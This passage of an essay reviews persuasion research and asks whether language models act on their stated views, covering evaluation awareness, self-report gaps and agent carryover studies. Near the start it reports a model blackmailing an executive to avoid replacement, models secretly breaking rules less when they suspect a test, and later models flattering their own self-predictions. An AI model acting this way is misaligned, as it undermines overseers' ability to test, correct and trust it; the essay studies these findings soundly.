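Orne's volunteers always knew that they were in an experiment, and language models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. When the researchers paired a test with a real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as the likelier one 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people.

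Models can behave very differently when they conclude that they are being tested. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 was placed in a fictional office where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The researchers told the model to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was a test. The researchers did not assign these conclusions at random, so the runs may have differed in other ways. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues came closer to an experiment by altering the models' written reasoning. Models secretly broke rules less often when their reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more often when it did not.

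In these studies, recognizing a test made models behave better. A model that recognizes a safety test may hide the behavior the researcher is looking for, unlike a good subject, who tries to confirm the hypothesis.

Recognizing the test could also make carryover appear where there is none. An hour of argument about buses followed by a broken computer program is an odd sequence, so a model may suspect a test more often than it would after a neutral conversation. Suppose that a model makes two fewer errors whenever it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 40 percent of the runs with arguments and 10 percent of the neutral runs. The runs with arguments will then average 0.6 fewer errors than the neutral runs (0.4 × 2 − 0.1 × 2), even if the model's stance on buses has no effect on its work.

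## Why are effects smaller outside the laboratory?

In 1959 Carl Hovland, whose group had studied the army films, compared two kinds of persuasion research whose findings seemed to conflict. Experimenters gave people a message and often found a large change in attitude. Survey researchers asked people what they had read or heard and what they thought, and concluded that the mass media changed few minds. Hovland argued that both could be right, because the experiments and surveys differed in many ways besides their method.

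Suppose a researcher tests a leaflet about buses on a class of students, and the bus company later puts the same leaflet through every door in the city. The table applies Hovland's main reasons to this case.

| | In the classroom | In the city |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Everyone reads the leaflet | Most people throw it away |
| Audience | Supporters and critics of the buses | Mostly supporters, who are likelier to read it |
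| Delay before measurement | Minutes | Weeks or months |
| Issue | Unimportant to students who live on campus | Important to people who commute every day |
| Setting | A teacher hands out the leaflet and nobody discusses it | People talk about it with family and friends |

Differences in how many people read a message, and in who they are, can produce a large gap on their own. Suppose that in both the classroom and the city, reading the leaflet raises critics' ratings of the buses by 1 point and supporters' by 0.2, since supporters' ratings are already high. In a class with equal numbers of each, the average rise is 0.6. In the city, a fifth of households read the leaflet, and nine in ten of those readers are supporters. The average rise is then 0.28 among readers (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1) and 0.056 across all households, less than a tenth of the classroom figure. *Effects of Mass Communication*,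 a review from the 1950s, adds selective perception as another cause. A critic who reads the leaflet may notice only the claims he can dispute.

The surveys could have missed a real effect because people misremember what they have read. But self-selection can't explain why the surveys found so little. It usually makes a message look more effective, because the people who read about buses already liked them.

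Hovland's reasons are compatible with a true classroom result. The leaflet did change the students' attitudes, though only under conditions that the city lacks. Other laboratory effects are false or overestimated because of chance, selective publication or participants who gave the answers they thought the researcher wanted. Repeating the original experiment in the same kind of classroom, with many more students and the study's purpose better disguised, helps to tell these cases apart. The effect should reappear if it is real but confined to its setting, and shrink or vanish if it is false.

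### How well does the laboratory predict the field?

*Research in the Psychological Laboratory* (Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman, 1999) compared laboratory and field effects on 38 topics, including aggression, helping and memory, and found considerable agreement. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) compared 217 pairs of effects from 82 meta-analyses and found that the agreement varied a good deal. Laboratory results predicted field results most reliably in industrial and organizational psychology. Effects from social psychology, which includes persuasion research, were the most likely to reverse direction between the laboratory and the field.

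A summary by the British Psychological Society attributes reversals in the direction of effects between the laboratory and the field partly to the many small effects in social psychology, because a small effect can change sign more easily than a large one. Suppose the true effect is 0.1 in both settings, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. Each estimate then has a 16 percent chance of falling below zero, and the two will have opposite signs about 27 percent of the time. With a true effect of 0.5, this would almost never happen. Some of the reversals may therefore be noise rather than evidence that people behave differently in the field.

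These reviews are also less informative about the size of effects than about their ranking. Reviewers usually measure the agreement between laboratory and field effects as a correlation across topics, and that correlation would be perfect even if every field effect were half the size of the matching laboratory effect.

Albarracin and Shavitt cite two meta-analyses on attitudes between social groups. Imagining contact with a member of another group improved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, mostly in laboratory studies. Field programs that brought ethnic groups together improved them by 0.28, although real contact might be expected to do more than imagined contact. The two treatments differ too much to compare cleanly, but Albarracin and Shavitt give two general reasons why laboratory effects are often stronger. Experimenters can prevent distractions, and they can reduce random error,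 which raises *d* even if ratings change by the same number of points.

### The studies nobody sees

Publication bias is the tendency for studies with significant results to be published more often than other studies. Journals may reject studies without significant results, or researchers may never write them up. The average published effect can therefore be much too large, even if every published study was done honestly and competently.

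Suppose that ten bus companies test the same reminder card. The card raises the share of residents who buy a monthly pass by 2 percentage points, but chance makes the ten results −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Their average is 2, which matches the true effect. With a standard error of 2.5 points, a result must reach 4.9 to be statistically significant, so only the last two qualify, and they average 5.5. If journals published both of these and, in the long run, one in ten of the others, the published average would be 4.25, more than twice the true effect.

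If each company had 25 times as many residents, the standard error would fall to 0.5, and the same pattern of luck would produce results between 1.2 and 2.8. All ten results would be significant and published, and the published average would be 2.

### Two kinds of nudge trial

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) measured this problem in research on nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that forbid no options and barely change their cost. A typical example is a simpler, more personal email reminding members of the armed forces to re-enroll in a savings plan. DellaVigna and Linos obtained the results of all the trials run by two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies, and compared them with trials published in academic journals.

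| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | 505,337 | about 23.5 million |
| Median number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Share who acted without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average increase from the nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

The published effect is six times as large. DellaVigna and Linos left out laboratory experiments and hypothetical choices, so both columns describe real behavior in the field, and the laboratory cannot explain the difference. A lack of academic expertise doesn't seem to explain it either, since the government trials that involved university faculty produced an average increase of only 1.0 point.

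The journals show signs of missing studies. DellaVigna and Linos took the most significant result from each published trial and found nine trials with *t* statistics between 1.96 and 2.96, just above the usual threshold, but only two in the equally wide band below it. From the full data, they estimated that a trial with no significant result was about a tenth as likely to be published as one with a significant result. Correcting for this reduced the published average from 8.7 to 3.9 points, a drop equal to 66 percent of the 7.3-point gap between the two samples.

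A fuller model that also included the nudges' characteristics attributed 77 percent of the gap to publication bias and about 20 percent to differences in the interventions. For example, 28 percent of the published nudges involved in-person contact, compared with less than 1 percent of the government ones. Published nudges also dealt more often with the environment, where effects were especially large. These shares are imprecise, with standard errors of 26 points for the 66 percent estimate and 19 points for the 77 percent estimate.

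The effects of publication bias and of the nudges' characteristics are also hard to separate. When DellaVigna and Linos adjusted for the characteristics and ignored publication bias, the gap shrank from 7.3 points to 2.4, so the characteristics seemed to explain two thirds of it. But trials of in-person nudges tend to be small, and small trials are published mainly when chance has inflated their results. Publication bias may therefore account for some of the apparent effect of in-person nudges.

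The researchers then simulated what would have happened to the government trials under academic conditions. The table gives the average published effect in percentage points.

| | Every trial appears | Publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Large samples | 1.40 | 2.43 |
| Small samples | 1.39 | 3.35 |

Small samples do not distort the average by themselves, but they make publication bias worse.

An increase of 1.4 points may still be worthwhile, because an email costs almost nothing. But it is smaller than people who know the literature expect. In a survey, the median prediction for the government trials was 4.0 points among academics and 1.95 among nudge practitioners.

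*Scaling Nudges* (2025) examines two other influences on nudges at scale, people's baseline motivation and substitution effects. For instance, a reminder to take the bus may have little effect on someone who doesn't want to ride. People who see a card advertising monthly passes may buy one instead of single tickets, which would raise pass sales but not the number of trips.

A nudge can change behavior without changing anyone's attitude, so these figures don't directly measure how far attitudes guide behavior. The lesson about publication still applies to persuasion research, where samples have often been as small as those in the academic trials or smaller.

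### Canvassers at the door

Election campaigns are a better test of Hovland's argument, because campaigners do try to persuade. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 field experiments on mail, telephone calls, canvassing and advertising in US elections, and added nine original studies. The table shows the pooled effects from the 40 experiments, in percentage points of support for the candidate or side the campaign favored.

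| Election and timing | Average effect | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

In the last two months before a general election, contact persuaded about one voter in 800. In the nine new studies, in which canvassers spoke with voters face to face, the average effect was also about zero.

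Kalla and Broockman attribute this to the setting. Near a general election, voters have already heard most of what a campaign could tell them, and the ballot shows each candidate's party. In a primary or a vote on a ballot measure, no party label separates the options, so an argument can have more influence. The contrast with ballot measures is convincing, since the two intervals do not overlap. The evidence on primaries and early contact is weaker than Kalla and Broockman suggest, because both of those intervals include zero. They point out that the early effect becomes clearly positive without one study that tested seven kinds of advertising, but it is risky to remove a study because its results differ from the rest.

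Neither low exposure nor opposing campaigns explain why effects are smaller outside the laboratory. Kalla and Broockman accounted for low exposure by using the effect on people the campaign actually reached, wherever they could calculate it. This is the average effect on everyone the campaign tried to reach, divided by the share it reached. If canvassers find a quarter of the voters on their list at home, and support rises by 0.5 points across the whole list, the effect on those they met is 2 points. An opposing campaign that doesn't know which voters are in the experimental group can't cancel the effect by answering the message for that group alone.

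Incompetent canvassing is also an unlikely explanation. Working America, the organization behind the nine studies, had larger effects than usual in a 2015 primary and a 2015 special election. Similar scripts from the same organization worked in some settings but not others, as we would expect if persuasion works only under certain conditions. Publication bias would not explain the near-zero average, since it usually makes effects look larger. Kalla and Broockman learned of at least five experiments with null results that nobody had written up.

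Most of these experiments used surveys to ask voters their choice. But some campaigns randomized whole precincts, which let researchers use official vote counts, and the average effect in those experiments was −0.02 points. The near-zero result therefore cannot be explained only by what people were willing to tell an interviewer.

Persuasion in the field can work, as the same two researchers showed in their study of doorstep conversations about transgender people. Voters may have had fewer settled views and heard fewer competing arguments on that subject than on the candidates for president or governor.

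### When the persuader is an AI

Experiments in which people talk with an AI fall between the laboratory and the field. Participants usually take part at home on their own computers, but the researchers pay them to finish the conversation, whereas an ordinary user who dislikes an argument can close the window. In the studies described earlier of conversations about conspiracy theories and British politics, the researchers recorded only what people said, so those studies don't show whether participants went on to act differently.

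To test whether changed attitudes lead to action, a researcher could end each conversation with a real petition, or let participants give part of their payment to charity, and record both attitudes and actions. The researcher would also need a comparison group that the AI asks to sign or donate without giving any arguments. People often agree to a request simply because someone makes it, so an AI that argues and then asks may collect signatures without changing anyone's attitude. Evidence for a link between attitude and action would be stronger if the arguments raised both support for the cause and the number of signatures above the comparison group's levels, and stronger still if the arguments that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures.

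### Different causes need different remedies

| Why the laboratory effect is larger | What it does to the result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Publication bias | Makes it too large | Register every study in advance and report them all |
| Small samples, when publication is selective | Makes the bias worse | Test more people and fewer versions of the message |
| Participants who try to please the researcher | Can make it too large | Present the outcome measure as a separate study |
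| Forced exposure | Confines it to people who read the message | Let participants ignore the message |
| A captive audience | Confines it to a mix of people that the message won't reach | Estimate the effect separately for supporters and critics |
| Immediate measurement | Confines it to the first few minutes | Measure again later |
| An unimportant issue | Confines it to weakly held views | Use an issue that participants care about |
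| No opposing message | Confines it to one-sided situations | Add the other side's arguments |

Researchers can apply most of the remedies in the lower half of the table in the laboratory. For example, a researcher could let half the students choose between the bus leaflet and a magazine, and require the others to read the leaflet. She could also show a random half of each group a reply from a motorists' association. If the effect remains when students have a choice but disappears when they see the reply, then opposing messages, rather than choice, are likely to weaken it in the city.

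The distinction also matters to the bus company, because printing more leaflets will not produce the effect if the published finding is false. If the effect is real but depends on a captive audience, the company could hand the leaflets to people at bus stops, who may wait ten minutes with little else to read.

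## Do language models act on the views they state?

A language model's stated views predict its behavior well when the behavior closely matches the question it was asked. If a model says it prefers one cause to another, it will almost always advise a user to donate to the one it prefers. The link weakens as the behavior becomes less related to the question, and nobody has yet shown convincingly that changing a model's stance on a topic changes its work on unrelated tasks. As in the human research, most of the evidence is correlational. Only a few experiments have changed a model's stance and then looked at what it did.

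### Models that describe themselves

Most early studies gave models personality tests written for people, so a mismatch with behavior might only have meant that traits such as extraversion don't suit a chatbot. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, always in a new conversation. The answers were consistent and fell into five traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests. On the same traits, 151 people rated 300 of the replies, and three language models rated nearly all 2,500.

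| Trait | Self-report and human ratings (*r*) | Model ratings and human ratings (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .51 |

The average of .09 has a 95 percent confidence interval from −.07 to .18. Poor ratings can't be the main reason the average is so low, because the human and model raters agreed fairly well. They agreed best on guardedness, where self-report was useless. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded.

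Verbosity is a partial exception. The human ratings of this trait had a reliability of only .31, so even a perfect self-report could correlate with them at no more than about .56 (√.31). The observed correlation of .40 is 71 percent of that maximum, but its interval runs from −.18 to .70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of this size would take about 50 models. Verbosity here also means only disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help, and a model's self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words it wrote (*r* = .12).

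The items asked models to describe their own behavior, with statements such as "I tend to refuse ambiguous requests," so these results don't show that models' attitudes fail to guide what they do. Maria may love the buses, ride them every day and still misjudge how many trips she takes. A model could likewise misjudge its own caution. The questionnaire's results also depended heavily on the form of the question. Contreras measured the same tendencies with direct statements and with short scenarios, and the two rankings of the models were practically unrelated (*r* = −.07).

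Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, studied altruism, which is closer to an attitude. Andric tested 24 models with a word-sorting task modeled on the Implicit Association Test, a questionnaire, and 17 choices between a selfish and an unselfish option. The choices correlated at .22 with the word-sorting scores and at .36 with the questionnaire scores, but neither correlation was statistically significant.

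These figures are roughly those found in people, although the title suggests that models don't act on the views they state. The average correlation Kraus found between attitudes and behavior was .38, and implicit measures correlate with human behavior at .10 to .28. With only 24 models, the interval for the questionnaire runs from −.04 to .66, which includes both no relationship and a strong one. The word-sorting task is also a poor measure of an implicit attitude. A model has no reaction time to measure, so Andric recorded whether it sorted words such as "generous" under other-interest and words such as "greedy" under self-interest. This is close to a vocabulary test, and 42 percent of the models scored above 0.9, where the maximum is 1.

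Andric also emphasizes that the models "claimed" 77.5 percent altruism but "acted" at 65.6 percent. The first figure is an average agreement rating converted to percent, and the second is the share of unselfish choices, so they aren't in the same unit. One choice was to keep all of $100 or donate all of it. If the choices had required smaller sacrifices, the models would probably have chosen the unselfish option more often, and the gap would have shrunk without any change in the models. Andric also told the models they were advising a friend, so any sacrifice would have been the friend's.

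### Written choices as behavior

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 settings that combined a country with a topic. For each value and setting, each model later chose between two written actions, one that expressed the value and one that rejected it. Shen and colleagues report poor alignment between stated values and chosen actions, with average scores from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini.

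The score they used, called F1, makes the mismatch look larger than it is. It ignores every case in which the model accepted the value both times:

F1 = 2 × rejected both times / (2 × rejected both times + mismatches)

Suppose that in 100 cases a model accepts the value in both tasks in 78, rejects it in both in 6, and is inconsistent in 16. It is consistent 84 percent of the time, but its F1 is 12 / 28, or 0.43. The seven models were inconsistent in 14 to 19 percent of cases. A model that accepted values at random 80 percent of the time in each task would be inconsistent in 32 percent, so the stated values helped predict the choices to some extent.

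Choosing between two descriptions of what somebody might do is very different from doing it, so a high match would mainly have shown that a model gives similar answers to similar questions.

The measured gap between a model's stated values and its choices also depends on which answers researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when models could give a neutral answer to abstract questions about their values, weak preferences dropped out and the rest matched the models' forced choices in concrete scenarios much better. When models could answer neutrally in the scenarios, many did so repeatedly, and the correlation between stated preferences and choices fell to about zero or below.

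### Does a closer match help?

Poor compatibility could explain Contreras's result, as it explained the weak correlation in the birth control study. An item about a general tendency is a weak guide to how a model will respond to 20 particular requests, and a questionnaire is a different setting from a chat.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this more directly by measuring nine models' behavior on nine existing evaluations, including tests of sycophancy, demographic bias and lying under pressure, and asking the models to predict it. On the sycophancy test, for instance, a model had to predict, for each school subject, how often it would give up a correct answer when a user objected. The researchers then varied how much the model knew about the test and whether the question was about the model itself.

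| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | .04 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI in general | .16 |
| Exact test questions, asked about itself | .24 |
| Exact test questions, asked about AI in general | .28 |
| How other models actually behaved, with no question asked | .53 |

A closer match did help, since showing a model the exact questions raised the correlation from .04 to .24. But the model did at least as well when predicting how capable AI agents in general would act. The improvement therefore came from knowing more about the test, with little sign that the model's knowledge of its own tendencies contributed. Asking about the model itself mainly made the answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents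 in general, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Models' behavior also varies with the setting. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues compared how open models from 2024, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, behaved in four roles: making a choice of their own, advising a user on daily life, recommending a strategy for a task, and carrying out the task. They scored 20 tendencies, such as organization and financial risk-taking. Within a role, profiles from two halves of the scenarios correlated at .93. Between roles, the average correlation was .76, and profiles from models' own choices correlated with those from carrying out tasks at only .63. A single questionnaire therefore couldn't closely match behavior in all four roles.

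The clearest evidence for compatibility comes from a study that measured preferences instead of self-descriptions. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had five leading models compare 72 entities that a user might donate to, two at a time, and used the comparisons to rank the entities for each model. In separate conversations, they measured four kinds of behavior.

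| Behavior | Link with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities to donate to | .94 to .98 in all five models |
| Willingness to give such advice at all | .57 to .83 in all five models |
| Accuracy on reading questions said to earn money for an entity | Positive in two models, negative in one, none in two |
| Success on longer tasks with tools | None found |

The link is strongest where the act has the same target as the preference and almost the same form. The advice is so close to the preference that we learn little from a high correlation, as with the women who had already decided to take the pill. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the model to use its own preferences.

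The reading questions are more interesting because the right answer doesn't depend on which entity will receive the money. Two models were more accurate for entities they preferred, with correlations of .55 and .64, but the differences in accuracy were small. Averaging over many questions can turn a small, steady difference into a large correlation, as with Weigel and Newman's combined environmental acts. One model also showed the reverse pattern, which makes a general rule unlikely.

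Compatibility therefore explains much of why some studies find a strong link between stated views and behavior and others find none. It doesn't explain all of it, because Blandfort and Pawar's models predicted their own behavior poorly even when given the exact questions.

Newer work also finds gaps between models' preferences and their behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking to the choices of seven recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-Plus. The ranking correctly predicted 94 percent of choices it had not been fitted to, yet the paper reports that the models' behavior did not fully match these consistent preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences to predict what models would do in the last round of economic games, when there is no future round to plan for. The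 predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would earn.

### After ten rounds of debate

None of these studies tried to change the models' views. Geng and colleagues, whose measures of stance and behavior were introduced earlier, did try. They had pairs of models debate 30 requests that raised safety questions and 30 moral dilemmas, and ran each pair three times. The table shows how often a model gave a different answer after the debate than before it.

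| Model | Changed its stated position | Changed its behavior |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% |

For three of the models, behavior changed less often than the stated position, as it usually does in people, but for Claude Sonnet 4 it changed more often. If both columns cover the same cases, Claude Sonnet 4's behavior must have changed in at least 15 percent of them while its stated position stayed the same, so changes in stated position can't have caused all of the changes in behavior.

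One possible cause is ordinary variation between runs. A model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. If it chooses a given action with probability *p*, two independent runs will differ with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*)

A model that chooses one of two actions 72 percent of the time will appear to change its behavior in 40 percent of cases when asked twice, even if nothing happens in between. To rule this out, researchers need control runs in which the model answers twice without a debate, or with a neutral conversation instead. Geng and colleagues describe no such control in the main text of their paper, so we don't know how much of the 40 percent is random variation.

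Random variation is unlikely to explain the changes in the models' stated positions. When the models rated their agreement from 0 to 100, GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points away from its original side after a debate, and Claude Sonnet 4 moved 19. In another part of the study, models read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing, and their stated positions tended to move toward the side they had read, which random variation would not favor.

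The behavioral results are harder to interpret. Geng and colleagues also had one model try to persuade another with a particular technique, such as giving information or encouraging empathy. The choice of technique affected the stated positions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but had no detectable effect on their behavior (*p* = .98). Claude Sonnet 4's behavior changed in 37 to 44 percent of cases whichever technique its partner used. Variation between runs would produce a steady rate like this, although any long conversation on the topic might too. However, behavior changed more often after more rounds of persuasion, which variation between runs would not explain unless longer conversations also make a model's choices less stable. Some of the change in behavior is therefore probably real, but the published percentages are upper limits.

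Even a real effect here would not be carryover, because each behavior, like GPT-4o's ratings of Putin, concerned the topic just discussed.

### From Mars colonies to web research

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks unrelated to the opinions they had stated. The models were agents, which carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser. An agent first gave its opinion on one of five issues, such as whether to limit the risks that the first Mars colonists may take. Later it either wrote a computer program and corrected it until it passed a set of tests, or researched a question such as how to help a friend quit smoking. The researchers used a measure of text similarity to confirm that claims about these issues had little to do with the tasks.

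What happened between the opinion and the task depended on the condition:

- **No conversation.** The agent went straight to the task.
- **Neutral conversation.** The agent received material that argued for nothing, such as a request for a cookie recipe.
- **Persuasive conversation.** The agent received one sentence, written by another model, that argued against its first opinion.

After the neutral or persuasive material, the agent went through three steps meant to commit it to a stance. It said whether it agreed, restated the position in its own words, and named something it would consider if the topic came up again. Jeong and colleagues then asked for its opinion again and gave it the task. The table shows the averages for gpt-4.1-nano, the model used in the main experiments.

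| Average per run | No conversation | Neutral | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research time, in seconds | 83.1 | 61.5 | 95.9 |
| Searches | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Different pages visited | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Different websites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Coding time, in seconds | 21.4 | 51.0 | 25.2 |
| Revisions to the program | 6.1 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| Average size of a revision | 8.3 | 5.0 | 7.9 |

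In a study by Jeong and colleagues, agents that had read a persuasive sentence spent 56 percent longer on research than agents in the neutral group and visited 16 percent more websites. The first group also finished coding in about half the time and made larger revisions. All of these differences were statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that persuasion about one subject can affect how an agent works on another.

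### An unusual control group

The first column, which covers agents that had no conversation, suggests a different reading, because the neutral group stands out on most measures. Compared with no conversation, a neutral conversation cut research time by a quarter and more than doubled coding time. The persuaded group's research took only 15 percent longer than with no conversation, and it visited slightly fewer websites. Its coding took 18 percent longer, so whether persuasion sped up or slowed down coding depends on the comparison group.

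A neutral conversation is normally a better control than no conversation, but only if it doesn't itself affect the agent's behavior. Here the agent was asked for a cookie recipe and then asked to commit to a stance, and this strange sequence may have influenced its work more than any argument did. In the comparison with no conversation, three of the seven research measures (time, searches and pages visited) differed at the usual significance threshold, but none of the three would remain significant after a standard correction for seven comparisons.

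The 750 persuasive research runs also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they all used the same five research tasks and five issues. More runs on these tasks would make the estimated averages more precise but would not show whether the pattern holds for other tasks.

### Stances that changed without an argument

The comparison assumes that the persuasive sentence changed the agents' opinions. In a separate test with 56 pairs of opposing claims, Jeong and colleagues measured how often a model changed its opinion and kept the new one through eight unrelated questions.

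| Model | No persuasion tactic | With a persuasion tactic |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 52% | 63–69% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 33% | 42–46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 66–81% |

About half of gpt-4.1-nano's opinions changed and stayed changed without any persuasion tactic, and another 29 percent changed and then changed back. Arguments raised the share of lasting changes by at most 18 percentage points, and with Llama they made lasting changes less common.

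Random variation can't account for this. The formula above gives at most 50 percent, when a model chooses each side half the time. But gpt-4.1-nano changed its first answer in 80 percent of the runs without a tactic, and Llama did so in 87 percent. Something in the procedure must have made the models change their answers. Repeating the question may be enough, since a model can treat the repetition as a hint that its first answer was wrong.

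Many agents in the neutral group may therefore have changed their stance too. If so, we can't use the difference between the neutral and persuasive groups to measure the effect of a changed stance, because both groups include agents that changed.

### Persuaded and unpersuaded agents

A more direct check compares only agents that read a persuasive sentence, setting the 491 research runs in which it worked against the 259 in which it failed. If the new stance caused the longer research, the unpersuaded agents should resemble the neutral group, which took 61.5 seconds. They took 97.9 seconds, and the persuaded agents took 94.8. The published standard deviations imply a 95 percent interval of about −14 to +8 seconds for the persuaded agents' time minus the unpersuaded agents' time, so a difference as large as the 34 seconds between the persuasive and neutral groups is very unlikely. Persuaded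 and unpersuaded agents also made about the same number of searches, 3.2 and 3.0 respectively.

This comparison isn't randomized, because the groups depend on which agents changed their minds. Agents that are easy to persuade might also research quickly, which could hide an effect of the new stance. The two groups did differ in smaller parts of the study, where persuaded agents searched more than unpersuaded ones after evidence-based arguments but less after arguments about whether it was permissible to cut in line at a deli.

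The quality of the research reports is slight evidence for an effect of stance. Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the reports from 1 to 5. Agents in the neutral group had an average overall grade 0.13 higher than agents with no conversation, while unpersuaded agents averaged 0.10 lower and persuaded agents 0.20 lower. The persuaded and unpersuaded groups therefore differ by only 0.10 points, and the paper gives no measure of uncertainty for either figure.

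The researchers also asked whether agents that were easier to persuade changed their behavior more. They gave the agents personas, each a one-sentence description of a style such as "polite, structured, and efficient", and paired each persona with each persuasion tactic. How easily agents were persuaded in each pairing did not reliably predict any change in behavior (*p* values from .083 to .854).

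I think this adds little evidence against carryover through stance. For gpt-4.1-nano, every combination had a rate of lasting change between 61 and 75 percent, and the percentages imply only about 28 trials for each, so the differences could easily be chance. If the combinations were all about equally easy to persuade, there were no differences in persuasion for behavior to correlate with.

In a final experiment, Jeong and colleagues skipped the conversation and told agents that they believed a claim, disbelieved it, or had no view. Believers made 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for disbelievers and 4.3 for neutral agents. But the prompt also told believers and disbelievers to act consistently with their view during the next task and to let it influence their judgment, so they may have been following an instruction rather than showing carryover. The result also fits poorly with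 the idea that a new belief drives the behavior, because believers searched less here, while agents in the persuasive condition had searched more.

The results show that an earlier conversation can change how a small model carries out an unrelated task, but they give little reason to think that the model's stance causes the change. The cookie recipe had as large an effect as the arguments, and agents that rejected the arguments behaved much like those that accepted them.

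### Old models and new ones

Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test newer leading models. They tested gpt-4.1-nano, which OpenAI released in April 2025 as the smallest and cheapest model in its family, and two models from July 2024. Newer leading models can work for hours on tasks far harder than a short program or a five-website report, so a stray influence has more steps over which to build up. But they may also be better at ignoring irrelevant text. We can't tell from the gpt-4.1-nano results which effect is larger.

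Studies of self-report have included more recent models. Blandfort and Pawar tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found no detectable improvement over smaller models in how well self-reports predicted behavior. The difference in correlation was .02, with an interval from −.12 to .17. But no published study seems to have tested carryover from an induced stance on a model released in 2026.

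The closest available evidence comes from Slama and colleagues, who found that five leading models did no better on long tasks when success would benefit an entity they preferred. Those tasks resemble real work more than a five-website report does. But the models already had these preferences, and the prompt linked them to the task by naming who would benefit. An argument about Mars has no such link to a later coding task, so we should expect an even weaker effect, if any.

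## Does a language model have anything like attitude strength?

Language models have something like attitude strength in some respects. Some of a model's answers stay the same when the question is reworded or someone argues against them, while others change, and some affect the model's work on tasks that don't call for those answers. But these features are less closely linked in models than in people. For instance, a model can apply a claim from its instructions to related tasks and still abandon it when someone challenges it. Most of the evidence also concerns facts, because researchers can score factual answers as right or wrong, so it may not apply to a stance on an issue like bus funding.

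### Stability and certainty

A person's attitude is stable if they still hold it a month later. The nearest equivalent in a model is giving the same answer in fresh runs and under different wordings. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for each of 2,000 cities, and then asked again. The published averages imply that the model changed about 12 percent of its answers when the second prompt hid the first answer and added no information. It changed none when it could see its first answer. A researcher who leaves the earlier answer in the context will therefore overestimate how stable a model's view is.

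Rewording can matter more than repetition. Contreras's models answered repeated items consistently, but ranked quite differently when scenarios replaced direct statements.

A researcher can measure a model's certainty by asking how sure it is or by reading off the probability it assigns to its answer. The second measure is almost the same as stability across identical runs, because a model repeats its high-probability answers more often. We learn more by testing how well the probability predicts whether the model keeps its answer when someone disagrees.

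Kumaran and colleagues tested this by telling Gemma that another model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the other latitude. If *c* is Gemma's confidence in its first answer and *a* is the adviser's accuracy, the confidence that should remain is

*c*(1 − *a*) / (*c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)*a*)

This falls below one half only when *c* is smaller than *a*, so switching makes sense only if the adviser is more likely to be right than the first answer was.

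| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Switching makes sense below this confidence | Gemma usually switched below this confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

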